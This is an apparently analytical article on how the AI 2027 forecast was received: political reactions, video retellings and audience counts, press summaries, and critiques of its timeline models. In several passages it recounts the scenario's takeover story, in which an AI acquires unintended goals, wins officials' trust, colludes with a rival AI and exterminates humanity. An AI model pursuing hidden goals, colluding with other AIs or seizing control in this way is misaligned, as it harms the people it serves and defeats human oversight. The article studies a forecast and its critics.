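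The scenario's defenders also cited the interview as a sign of how far it had reached. In an online debate some months later, one of them argued that it was an immense achievement for any single piece of writing to get a vice president to treat a pause as conceivable. But Douthat had proposed the pause, and Vance had only declined to rule it out. The interview is better evidence that the scenario reached the top of the government than that it changed anyone's mind there.

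### The scenario as a warning about China

A critic in the same debate drew the opposite lesson from Vance's answer, arguing that most people had read AI 2027 as a warning about competition with China. A Chinese company is the rival for most of the story. China's AI is misaligned in both endings, and only an American AI is ever brought under control, so making AI safe and making sure America wins seem like the same task. The critic also suspected that Alexander's rewriting had emphasized the thriller at the expense of the safety argument. If AI 2027 was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, the critic thought, it had failed completely.

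The plot gives some support to this reading, but the endings count against it. The outcome depends on whether an American committee chooses to race or slow down. If it races, the AIs kill Americans and Chinese alike. If it slows down, China carries on, as Vance feared, but the United States still comes out ahead because it has far more computing power. Anyone who read both endings would therefore have found one answer to Vance's question, although it depends on America starting with a large enough lead.

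Vance also probably did not learn to think this way from AI 2027. He had spoken at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, seven weeks before the scenario appeared. The law firm Mintz (2025) listed four aims from the speech, the first of which was to keep American AI the global gold standard. It also noted that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported his warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Another participant in the online debate made a similar point about Washington in general, saying that officials there had seen new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade.

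The team's answer to the China reading was that AI 2027 recommends nothing. A footnote in the scenario states this, and Kokotajlo repeated it to Douthat a week before the Vance episode. He later added that the government in the story was meant to look incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists, and that the team was working on a branch in which it did better. These replies explain what the team intended but don't settle what a politician would take from the story. Kokotajlo himself had told Douthat that a president would be very sympathetic to arguments about China. Vance, who skipped the podcast, would not have heard the disclaimer there.

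### Later statements by Vance and the White House

As of early October 2026, neither Vance nor the White House was known to have publicly credited AI 2027 with a decision or a change of view. The paper may have influenced them privately, but that would be hard to detect from outside. Vance's public positions stayed close to those he held before he mentioned the paper.

The closest comparison is from September 2026, when reporters asked Vance about calls for a pause, much as Douthat had sixteen months earlier. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published a long essay arguing that the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI. According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), Vance said the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly", but that China was in a long-term race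 with the United States and America had to stay ahead. He did not endorse a pause. He also found it odd that AI companies were begging for regulation, and compared it to a Trojan horse. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quoted him as saying he didn't think Americans "should be scared of anything".

Two weeks later, Vance came closer to addressing the scenario's central fear, an AI takeover. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reported that he dismissed the idea that AI could become like Skynet, the hostile system in the *Terminator* films, and seize nuclear weapons or unleash killer robots. He did warn that the most powerful models already posed serious cybersecurity risks. The takeover in AI 2027 is quieter, because the AI first wins officials' trust. A person could reject the film version and still worry about this one, but Vance gave no sign that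 he did.

His views on work hardly changed either. In August 2025, NTD's *VP Vance* (2025) reported that he was still "very skeptical" that AI would destroy everyone's job. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026), a June 2026 profile, found it unclear how his thinking would turn into policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on workers.

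Vance continued to worry about AI in moral and religious terms. In the NBC News interview of May 2026, which the blogger intuitivefred888 (2026) reposted, he suspected that if people "make it through this successfully", the pope and the Church would deserve much of the credit. The same month he told Air Force Academy graduates that humans, not machines, must make decisions over life and death. Lotz (2026) mentioned that speech in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, a report on a September podcast in which Vance said that a burial ceremony for a retired AI model made him very uncomfortable and called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". These remarks follow from what he told Douthat about chatbots and the Church, and have little to do with an intelligence explosion.

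Vance returned to Douthat's podcast in June 2026, but neither man mentioned AI. The transcript, Douthat's *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*, covers a peace deal with Iran, Vance's religious memoir and his disagreements with the pope.

President Trump was blunter than Vance. In July 2026, Axios wrote that the administration had just come around to the idea of AI safety. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, though he also said his administration had stopped AI companies from doing harmful things. Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* reported that he dismissed the wave of warnings as a "SICK conspiracy". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributed his refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China. On 2 October, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in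 *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) that Vance had compared the excitement over AI and the attempts to regulate it to governments' response to the Covid-19 pandemic.

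## Video retellings and the size of the audience, 2025 to 2026

The YouTube film *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* retells AI 2027 in 34 minutes and includes both endings. It came out seven weeks after Vance mentioned Kokotajlo's paper, and a clip of his remark appears in the opening minute. By March 2026 the film had more than 10 million views, while the authors had reported almost a million visitors to their website in the first few weeks. Many of the people who know the story therefore probably got it from this film or another retelling.

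### The 80,000 Hours film

The film came from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on major world problems. Early in 2025 it decided to concentrate on AGI, and Chana Messinger joined to run a new video program. Aric Floyd, a former actor, presented the film and wrote it with its director, Phoebe Brooks. Kokotajlo gave them an interview. The credits include thanks to him, to Lifland, and to Max Harms, who had published a list of doubts about the scenario.

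The film came out on 9 July 2025 as the first long film on a new channel, AI in Context. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), a newsletter sent to about 500,000 people, recommended reading the report but offered the film to anyone who didn't have time. One viewer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had been avoiding AI 2027 for their mental health, and that Floyd's manner had helped them get through the dark parts.

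In a retrospective posted on 24 December, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that the team made the film in about nine weeks. Writing took three or four weeks, shooting took three days, and editing took four and a half weeks. The direct costs were about $50,000, and staff time brought the total to roughly $160,000. Abramovitch (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, had earlier reported a total of $126,000, using figures from Floyd. The direct costs are the same in both accounts, and the totals differ only because staff time was valued differently.

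Neither account lists any spending on advertisements for the film. 80,000 Hours credited the newsletter, posts by other video makers, and repeated testing of titles and thumbnail images. The number of likes suggests that most viewers found the film without an advertisement. A video maker who replied to Abramovitch pointed out that bought views produce very few likes, citing a podcast with 50 likes for 20,000 views (0.25%). The film had 363,413 likes by December 2025, about 4% of its views.

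The team had expected the film to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. A forum user counted 178,000 on the third day. According to 80,000 Hours, the film had nearly 2 million views after a week and more than 3 million after a month, and it later reached 5.1 million. The total was 8.9 million in late December. *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reported on 10 March that it had recently passed 10 million. By then growth had slowed a great deal, with only a little over a million views added in eleven weeks.

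### What the film kept and what it changed

The film follows the plot closely, from the theft of Agent-2 to the committee's vote. Just before the vote, Floyd asks viewers to pause and decide what they would do on the committee, much as readers of the website choose an ending.

Some of the changes make the story more dramatic. In the film, OpenBrain keeps its best models for itself, so the public never sees the full version of Agent-1. In the AI Futures Project's original, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026 and becomes secretive only with later models. The film also says that a cheaper version, Agent-1-mini, starts replacing people in almost any job done on a computer, "probably yours", and that major protests break out across the United States. In the original, by late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others, junior programmers are struggling, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

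The film softens the race ending. Consensus-1 pursues its own aims, and humanity "eventually" goes extinct because it is in the way. Floyd gives no date and doesn't mention the biological weapons or the drones. The slowdown ending takes less than two and a half minutes, compared with four for the race ending, and leaves out the coup in China and the bargain over resources in space. It keeps the authors' worry about power, with Floyd calling it scary that even in the good ending fewer than a dozen people would control most of the Earth's resources.

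Floyd goes further than the scenario in concluding that no grand discovery or fundamental problem seems to stand between us and AGI. The 80,000 Hours podcast played the film's soundtrack before its interview with Kokotajlo, who repeated what he had told Hard Fork, that the path to superintelligence includes fundamental changes in method.

Near the end of the film, Floyd says that events are very unlikely to go exactly as the scenario depicts, and that it is "not prophecy". He then plays several objections. One speaker thinks the slowdown ending makes AI far too easy to control and compares that ending to a fantasy story. Another thinks AGI will take at least a decade, and a third guesses 2031. The film gives outside critics more room than the scenario's main page does.

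The video omits several of the authors' warnings. Floyd introduces AI 2027 as a month-by-month prediction but doesn't explain that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and that their medians were later. He also leaves out their statements that the forecast is much less well grounded after 2026 and that the leap to superhuman AI could take five times as long. The description under the video does link to a post about Kokotajlo's 2028 median.

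The objections also come late, in a chapter that starts at 26 minutes 30 seconds. The average viewing covered 29% of the film, or just under ten minutes. At that point Chinese spies have just stolen Agent-2, and neither ending has begun. Viewing times vary widely, from a few seconds to the whole film, but many viewers must have seen part of the story and none of the criticism.

The clip of Vance also changes his meaning slightly. His words about being worried originally followed his remarks on chatbots and cybersecurity, but here they follow Floyd's statement that the world listened when Kokotajlo made his forecast, which makes Vance seem worried about the forecast itself.

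Of the viewers who rated the film, 97.3% chose "like" over "dislike". 80,000 Hours collected complaints that the film was speculative and alarmist, framed AI as a contest between the US and China, and was too credulous about what language models could do. A forum user objected that viewers would not realize how much the forecast depended on the authors' judgment. This criticism seems fair, because the film covers Kokotajlo's record and calls the report thoroughly researched but doesn't explain how the authors arrived at their dates.

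### Broadcasters, other channels and translations

Three weeks later, BBC World Service released its own version, *AI2027* (2025), an eight-minute film dated 1 August that illustrated the story with AI-generated video. Gary Marcus, whom the authors had thanked for reviewing a draft, told the BBC that the scenario was not impossible but "extremely unlikely to happen soon". He liked how vivid it was and thought it gave people a useful reason to ask whether governments were doing enough. Larsen then described the slowdown ending and the danger of so few people holding so much power. The BBC film gave critics about twice as large a share of its running time as the 80,000 Hours film did.

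The BBC's video gave the wrong date for the extinction. In it, the AI releases its biological weapons "in the mid-2030s", after years in which people are happy with their new leaders. The scenario puts this in mid-2030, less than two years after the rival AIs merge. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, quoted the original sentence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), and so did a Des Moines magazine, Cityview (2026). Somebody at the BBC probably misread "mid-2030" as "mid-2030s". The chapter list under the video on BBC World Service's channel gives a specific year, in the heading "Humanity is wiped out in 2035".

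The error grew as others repeated the story. In its description of the video, the BBC said AI would go rogue in 2027 and cause extinction within a decade. Free Press Journal's *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, an Indian news item about the BBC film, seems to have added ten years to 2027, and told readers that AI would destroy humanity by 2037. That was seven years later than the date in the scenario, though the forecast had not changed.

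The BBC also covered the scenario on television, in a 24-minute episode of the technology program *Tech Now*. The BBC News episode, *AI and the Future of Humanity*, aired on 2 August 2025 with the reporter Joe Tidy. BBC World Service wrote in its description of the online film that AI 2027 had "spurred many viral videos".

YouTube presenters had been summarizing the scenario since April. One of the longest films, *AI 2027: A Realistic Scenario of AI Takeover*, came from Species, an independent channel run by Drew Spartz. It lasts almost 38 minutes, longer than the 80,000 Hours film. Spartz told Abramovitch that he had spent about $100,000 on all the videos on his channel, not counting his own time. In a retrospective, 80,000 Hours reported that *AI Made a Movie About Its Own Future*, by the YouTube presenter Mithuna Yoganathan, did 8.1 times as well as her average video. It also called the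 BBC film an outlier success for the broadcaster but gave no view count.

The story also reached people who don't speak English. The scenario's website now has a language menu. In 2025, researchers who searched Chinese-language platforms described nine examples of discussion, including news coverage, a forum thread, personal blogs and videos on Bilibili. The BBC film had a Vietnamese machine translation within a day or so. None of these has a published audience figure, and neither does the audio version on the scenario's website.

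### How visitors became readers

Claims that AI 2027 had an audience in the millions began soon after it was published. In *AI CEO*, a video from April 2025, the host of AI Explained said that the scenario had "millions and millions of views online". He didn't say what kind of views, and he may have been including views of social media posts about the scenario, which can count anyone who scrolls past.

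The AI Futures Project's own count of website visitors, from later that month, was lower and more specific. After the film came out, host Luisa Rodriguez repeated the count accurately on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that something like a million people had visited in the first few weeks and that the number was surely much higher by then. She separately mentioned that video adaptations had millions of views.

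A year later, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) no longer made this distinction. Introducing an interview that Kokotajlo recorded in late July 2026, they described AI 2027 as "a scenario read by millions, including US Vice President Vance". They referred to readers instead of visitors and used "millions", Rodriguez's earlier word for video views, for the document itself, without giving a new count.

The main published figures measure several different things:

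| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | "Millions and millions" | Views online, of an unstated kind | *AI CEO* |
| Late April 2025 | Almost 1 million | People who visited the website | AI Futures Project |
| Late April 2025 | 166,000 | People who watched the Patel interview | AI Futures Project |
| Mid-July 2025 | Nearly 2 million | Views of the 80,000 Hours film | 80,000 Hours |
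| Early August 2025 | More than 3 million | Views of the same film | 80,000 Hours |
| Later in 2025 | 5.1 million | Views of the same film | 80,000 Hours |
| After July 2025 | "Something like a million" | Website visitors in the first few weeks | 80,000 Hours |
| After July 2025 | "Millions" | Views of video adaptations | 80,000 Hours |
| December 2025 | 8.9 million | Views of the 80,000 Hours film | 80,000 Hours |
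| December 2025 | 1.4 million | Hours that people spent watching it | 80,000 Hours |
| March 2026 | More than 10 million | Views of the same film | Messinger and Floyd |
| Summer 2026 | "Millions" | Readers of the scenario | Rodriguez and Cox |

The claim in the last row could be true. The website had been online for almost sixteen months by then, and the film, Vance's remark and a good deal of news coverage had all sent people to it. But the last actual count of visitors, from April 2025, was below one million.

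### What the figures allow

Adding these numbers together could count the same person several times. Someone might open AI 2027 on a work computer and return to it that evening on a phone. They might then follow the "Watch" link, which the AI Futures Project has put beside the authors' names, watch the 80,000 Hours film in two sittings, and hear its soundtrack again on the podcast a month later. This person could count as two website visitors, two film views and one podcast play. The film's description also links to the scenario, so viewers can become website visitors too.

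The counts also miss people. A teacher who shows the film to a class adds one view, and a reader who receives the PDF by email adds no visit to the website. People who saw the BBC's television program or a translated video don't appear in the published figures.

Watching time gives a better idea of how many people could have seen the whole film. The 1.4 million hours would amount to about 2.5 million complete viewings if everyone had watched all 34 minutes at normal speed. The true number by December 2025 must have been lower, because some people watched only part of the film.

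The number of people who watched at least part of the film is harder to estimate. It had about 363,000 likes by December, and YouTube lets each account like a video only once, so at least that many accounts had opened it. The audience was almost certainly much larger. If fewer than 2 million people had produced the 10 million views, they would have started the film more than five times each on average, which is unlikely for a half-hour documentary.

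The strongest claim the evidence supports is that several million people had seen at least part of a video about AI 2027 by March 2026. About a million people visited the website in its first weeks, but it is unknown how many of them also watched a video or how many people read the scenario to the end.

80,000 Hours guessed that an hour spent watching video was worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading its website, because viewers were less likely to be the people it wanted to reach and were probably paying less attention. It said it had little information about who was watching the film or whether it changed what they did.

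Better unpublished figures may already exist. If the AI Futures Project records clicks on the website's buttons for the two endings, it could report how many people reached that point and which ending they chose first. 80,000 Hours could publish YouTube's estimate of unique viewers and the share still watching when the critics appeared.

Measuring the combined audience for all the versions would require a survey. Researchers could ask a random sample of adults whether they had heard of AI 2027, whether they had read it or seen a video about it, and how it ended. They should also ask about an invented title, since some people say they recognize any title they are asked about.

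## How reporters and readers summarized it in 2025

The 80,000 Hours film retold AI 2027 in about half an hour. Journalists often had only a paragraph or a sentence, so they had to leave out most of the story. Several mentioned the ending in which humans go extinct but not the one in which they survive, and others mentioned neither.

### Eleven summaries

Eleven English-language pieces from 2025, from different kinds of publication, show some of the variety in how reporters and readers summarized AI 2027. A few are unusually careful or unusually wrong. They are not a representative sample, so they don't show how common each mistake was in the press as a whole.

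The Star reprinted Kevin Roose's New York Times column from the week AI 2027 was launched. Douthat (2025) introduced his interview with Kokotajlo to Times newsletter readers in *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* Wong (2025) mentioned the scenario in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an Atlantic article about people who fear that AI will destroy humanity.

The regional example is Douglas Burns's column in the Des Moines magazine Cityview, *We will all be dead by 2030, credentialed forecast on artificial intelligence* (2025). Three more examples come from popular news outlets: The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, Digital Journal's *Will AI destroy humanity?* and the Free Press Journal item about the BBC film. The first two are undated, but both call the forecast new.

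The other four writers had a closer interest in the subject. Soon after Vance said he had read AI 2027, Marcus criticized it in his newsletter post *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. Vitalik Buterin wrote *My response to AI 2027*, and El Louadi (2025) discussed the scenario in a scholarly paper, *Humanity in the Age of AI*. Tatler's *AI 2027 our wake up call* is by a student at Lakeside School in Seattle who had spent the summer studying the scenario.

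In the table, "yes" under uncertainty means that the writer reported the forecasters' own serious doubts or wide ranges. "Partly" means that the writer used only a phrase such as "could" or "best guess". Douthat, Wong, Buterin and El Louadi summarized the scenario in a few sentences, and their ratings cover only those sentences.

| Summary, 2025 | Scenario or prediction? | Both endings? | Authors' uncertainty? | Right dates? | Quotes a critic? |
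|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Star, 4 April | Both | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Douthat, 16 May | Prediction | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Marcus, late May | Scenario | In a footnote | Yes | Partly | Yes, and is one |
| The Week, undated | Prediction | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Cityview, 2 July | Both | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| *My response to AI 2027*, 10 July | Both | Yes | Partly | Yes | Writer is one |
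| Free Press Journal, 4 August | Both | No | No | No | Unnamed |
| Wong, 21 August | Scenario | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Tatler, by September | Both | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| El Louadi, 1 December | Prediction | No | No | Vague | Writer is one |
| Digital Journal, undated | Both | Named only | Yes | Yes | No |

### What the summaries kept and lost

Whether writers called AI 2027 a "scenario" made little difference to how accurately they described it. The Free Press Journal used the word but still presented AI 2027 as a research paper predicting the end of humanity. It also said the AI systems were originally meant to optimize global decision-making, which is not in the story. AI 2027 itself uses the language of both prediction and scenario, beginning its first sentence with "We predict" and its second with "We wrote a scenario".

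Two writers each fitted both endings into one sentence, so lack of space doesn't fully explain why other summaries left endings out. Douthat described a choice between a superintelligence tamed to serve humans and one that escapes their control. Buterin wrote that by 2030 the result would be either utopia "from the US perspective" or annihilation "from any human's perspective". His first phrase hints that America dominates the world in the happier ending, which most summaries missed.

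Tatler's student writer included both endings but thought the slowdown required perfect coordination between competing nations. In the story, one American company slows down and the United States stays ahead. The article also called extinction the more likely ending. That was a reasonable inference, since the race ending seemed most plausible to the authors, who wrote it first for that reason.

Digital Journal named the two endings without explaining what happens in either, and it mistook OpenBrain for an AI system. But it was the only one of the news articles to quote the authors' doubts at any length, including their admission that they had set themselves "an impossible task" and their comparison of it to predicting a third world war.

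Five of the eleven mentioned neither the slowdown ending nor the choice that leads to it. Three of these described only disaster. Wong described how AI could become all-powerful by 2027 and "from there, extinguish humanity". The Free Press Journal wrote only about extinction, and El Louadi said the authors asserted that superintelligence would "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Roose reported Kokotajlo's own estimate as a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, with no ten-year limit.

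The other two, Roose's column and The Week's article, also left out the extinction. Roose wrote that the scenario ends in late 2027, with Agent-4 threatening to go rogue. The story splits into two endings at that point, and the race ending continues for years. Roose did ask Kokotajlo how 2030 might look if things went well or badly, but readers could not have told from the column that AI 2027 includes both possibilities.

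Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the danger of AI takeover, thought this kind of coverage was too mild. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he was annoyed at people for "burying the lede", which he said was that the scenario's authors saw a strong chance that everyone would be effectively dead in six years.

None of the eleven explained that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and that their medians were later. Marcus came closest when he looked at the graph in the timelines supplement and told readers that all the forecasters allowed for superhuman coding arriving much later, possibly after 2050.

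Summaries that quoted a critic could still mislead readers by leaving out the authors' doubts. The Week, for example, followed its account of the forecast with Marcus's view that we almost certainly have many years to prepare, if not decades. The authors' medians for the superhuman coder, the first milestone, ranged from 2028 to 2030, but a reader of The Week would naturally conclude that they were sure about 2027.

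Five of the eleven headlines contained a question. An editor can mention extinction in a question without predicting it, but people who read only the headline still learn to associate the scenario with doom or a particular year. Digital Journal admitted in its first line that its headline was stark. The Free Press Journal asked whether AI would destroy humanity in ten years, then promised footage of "exactly how it will happen". The New York Times also used a question for Douthat's newsletter, while its headline for his interview included both a question and an answer, total AI domination.

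### The "dead by 2030" column

Cityview had the clearest mismatch between a headline and its article. It said in the headline that "we will all be dead by 2030" and attributed this there to a "credentialed forecast".

The claim rests on a passage that Burns quoted from late in the race ending. In mid-2030, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They quietly infect almost everyone before the AI triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors, such as sailors on submarines.

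In AI 2027, this happens only after a series of other events:

| Condition in the scenario | In Burns's column | In the headline |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research in 2027, the authors' most likely year but earlier than their medians | Gives 2027, but not the medians | Missing |
| Agent-4 acquires goals that OpenBrain did not intend | Missing | Missing |
| A committee knows of the warning signs and votes 6–4 to continue | Missing | Missing |
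| The American and Chinese AIs make a bargain with each other | Missing | Missing |
| The story follows the race ending and not the slowdown | Calls this the "most grim scenario" and describes the other near the end | Missing |

The headline's most serious omission is the committee's vote. If two of the six members in the majority had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have stopped using Agent-4. The scenario is partly about whether people act on a warning, but the headline doesn't mention that anyone had a decision to make.

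Cityview summarized the scenario much better in the text. Burns quoted at length from the last paragraphs of the slowdown ending, including the elections in China and the settlement of the solar system, and called that ending utopian. But he had already told readers that AI would outthink people and then kill them. He also presented the final line of the race ending, about a glorious future "but not with us", as the conclusion of the whole forecast.

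He also got a date wrong. He wrote that humans realize they are obsolete by 2027, but the passage he quoted describes people trading with a robot economy, which the AIs don't build until 2028.

### Marcus's objection and the case for concrete writing

Gary Marcus, who had read "a little piece" of AI 2027 in draft, called the finished version "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He thought it was good fiction, suggested that Netflix buy it, and mostly supported the aim of frightening people into action. He objected that it used storytelling to make up for a lack of evidence.

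Marcus argued that AI 2027 never explained how each AI system leads to the next. Agent-2, for instance, improves by training on synthetic (AI-generated) data. He agreed that this had helped with math and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check an AI-generated account of a future drone war between India and Pakistan that way. He thought that for Agent-3, AI 2027 merely named techniques that sounded like something from *Star Trek*. He also criticized the scenario for ignoring the field's history of missed deadlines, such as the driverless cars that people in 2012 expected within five years.

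He then tried to estimate how likely the whole story was. If it needs eight independent critical steps, each with a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 5% chance assigned to each step, which Marcus called generous but did not derive. At 50% per step, the result is about 0.4%, and at 90% it is about 43%. The steps also aren't independent, because an AI that could automate coding would make later breakthroughs easier. The calculation covers only this route, and people could lose control of AI in many other ways.

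His comparison with a psychology experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky was stronger. They described an invented woman called Linda, and people often thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail made the description more believable but less probable. The detail in AI 2027 can have the same effect on readers, even if they accept its main claims.

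Marcus liked the timelines supplement better, calling it thoughtful. But he pointed out that it showed at most that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027, and that only one of the three sets of forecasts gave this even a 50% chance. He complained that the thriller-style scenario conveyed none of this.

His own summary had gaps. He wrote in the main text that the authors "don't describe any other scenarios", then acknowledged in a footnote that there were two and that he was discussing the darker one. He dated Agent-5 to 2028 and said it "does us all in", but the attack in the story comes two years later. He also called the takeover a "bloodless coup", which fits the slowdown ending's peaceful revolution in China much better than a biological attack.

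Later summaries left out the second ending entirely. The Week attributed its account of AI 2027 to Marcus's post and mentioned neither ending. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus later summarized AI 2027 as the scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and "in short order kills us all".

In *AGI*, an April episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2025) had also described AI 2027 as elaborate science fiction about the supposed inevitability of AGI.

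In the foreword to AI 2027, the AI Futures Project explained that it wrote a detailed scenario because claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague". It argued that describing the whole picture had made the team notice questions and connections it would otherwise have missed, and that concrete predictions would let people work out years later who was right. Kokotajlo told Roose that a scenario was also a convenient way to explain your view to others.

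Marcus suspected that the team had started with a nightmare scenario and added vivid detail. The team said it wrote one period at a time without aiming for any particular ending, then threw the result away and started again. Outsiders cannot check this, and a team that already feared AI takeover might have written a takeover ending anyway. But the method at least made the team explain how each stage followed from the previous one.

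In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in a preliminary update in July 2026. They could calculate these figures only because the scenario made specific predictions. But the 2025 chapters mostly extended existing trends, so the grade is weak evidence about the later takeover, which Marcus doubted far more.

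### Who was responsible for the flat readings

Some critics blamed the authors for how people read AI 2027. They thought a year in the title and a date for every event would make readers treat the story as a firm prediction. Marcus said the authors had crafted it to look like science, with clickable graphs and numerous citations. Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* called the effect an "illusion of rigor". Roose had warned at the launch that dramatized predictions could turn into apocalyptic fantasies and miss duller outcomes, such as AI that generally behaves well.

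The AI 2027 team replied that anyone who looked could find the caveats and the research. Five days after publication, Alexander noticed that a lot of people seemed to have missed the supplements, which he thought turned a "cool story" into a serious contribution to the debate. Kokotajlo later said, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, that 2027 had never been a certainty. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, wrote that summaries didn't do AI 2027 justice, because its purpose was to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions like doom or utopia. They called the new scenario "a recommendation, *not* a prediction", a distinction many readers of AI 2027 had missed.

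The authors deserve most of the blame for the missing medians, because the foreword did not mention them until November 2025. The AI Futures Project then added a note about them "to prevent misunderstandings" and said it didn't know exactly when AGI would be built.

The authors are harder to blame for summaries that left out the slowdown ending, because the foreword mentions both endings and anyone who reads the story on the website has to choose between them. Some of the people who summarized it may never have read that far. The Free Press Journal seems to have worked mainly from the BBC's video, so it would probably have given its readers the 2037 date however clearly the authors had labeled their forecast.

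## Longer forecasts in 2025 and the "delayed doom" stories of January 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later during 2025, while the audience for AI 2027 was still growing. The changes became a popular news story only in January 2026, when several newspapers reported that an AI expert had pushed back his forecast for the possible end of humanity. Much of the delay they reported came from comparing two different kinds of forecast.

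### Titotal's critique

On 19 June 2025, eleven weeks after the launch, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published the most thorough examination of the authors' dates, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. It went through the equations and code behind the superhuman coder forecast. Titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, and one YouTube video about it already had millions of views. Titotal told readers at the outset that none of the authors had a median of 2027, and that the critique was about the research they offered to show that 2027 was plausible.

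The task-length model, the simpler of the two, used the length of tasks at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. This length started at 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave about a 40% chance that the length would double at regular intervals, and a similar chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that 3.645, and so on. Titotal added up the whole series:

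4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Because infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, the starting point hardly matters. Titotal noted that an AI limited to one-nanosecond tasks in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if that meant handling tasks a trillion years long. A Reddit user had run a similar test with the AI 2027 code, cutting the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. Peter Johnson had complained about the same feature in April.

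Titotal accepted that such a curve might be a reasonable approximation for a few years, but found no good evidence for this one. To show how little could be concluded from the data, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 measurements. Both fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other reached tasks a few months long.

The AI 2027 team liked that demonstration and said it would have suited its own blog. It still defended the accelerating trend in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which it published shortly before releasing a new model in December. The team argued that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has no longest task, so the trend has to reach infinity at some point. It also thought that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks would take fewer new skills than going from one minute to two. It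 decided that it should have given acceleration more than its original 45% weight. These arguments support some kind of acceleration, but they don't show that each doubling should take exactly 10% less time. Lifland had already accepted that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary.

### What the authors conceded

Titotal also found outright mistakes. When titotal ran the model backwards, the results implied that AI research was progressing 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The authors traced the discrepancy mostly to a bug, which they fixed, and admitted that they had not checked how the model fitted the past before publishing it.

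The mistake that most affected general readers was in a graph in one of the scenario's boxes. Alexander and Kokotajlo later posted versions of it online to compare new AI systems with the forecast, and Alexander called it "AI 2027's prediction". But the curve didn't come from the model, so anyone who used it to check whether AI was on schedule wasn't using the model's forecast. Lifland told titotal the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, and later agreed that it wasn't representative. The caption also gave the acceleration as 15% per doubling when the model used 10%, and the original version put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

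In the more complicated model, benchmarks and gaps, the authors had drawn a curve to estimate when AI would master a set of research problems. Titotal discovered that the code used dates the forecasters had chosen instead of this curve. Lifland said the curve had informed those choices, and agreed to explain this better. Titotal had first called the write-up's treatment of these dates a falsehood, but withdrew the word after finding the dates in one of its tables.

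The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. They calculated that the corrections together, including a few of their own, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Fixing the bug that titotal had found accounted for nine of the 27 months' delay.

Lifland's final forecast needed less revision because in April he had already set his median for the superhuman coder at 2030, allowing for the possibility that the models were wrong. In his first reply to titotal, he wrote that the criticisms would not significantly change the team's overall median, but he later edited the reply to say that they plausibly would.

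After talking with Lifland, Kokotajlo explained that they had first set the story's 2027 date from his own median at the time, using general arguments and a crude early version of benchmarks and gaps, so the bug was not the reason for the date. This makes the errors less damaging to the story, but it also means that the published models were weaker independent evidence for 2027 than readers might have assumed.

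One forum user suspected that the authors had adjusted the inputs until the results matched their intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried not to, but had probably done so to some extent. He considered adding a prominent warning that the forecast relied on judgment, but hesitated because he feared that people outside the field would dismiss it as useless. Writing for specialists and the public on the same website made this a difficult choice, but without the warning, general readers lacked information they needed.

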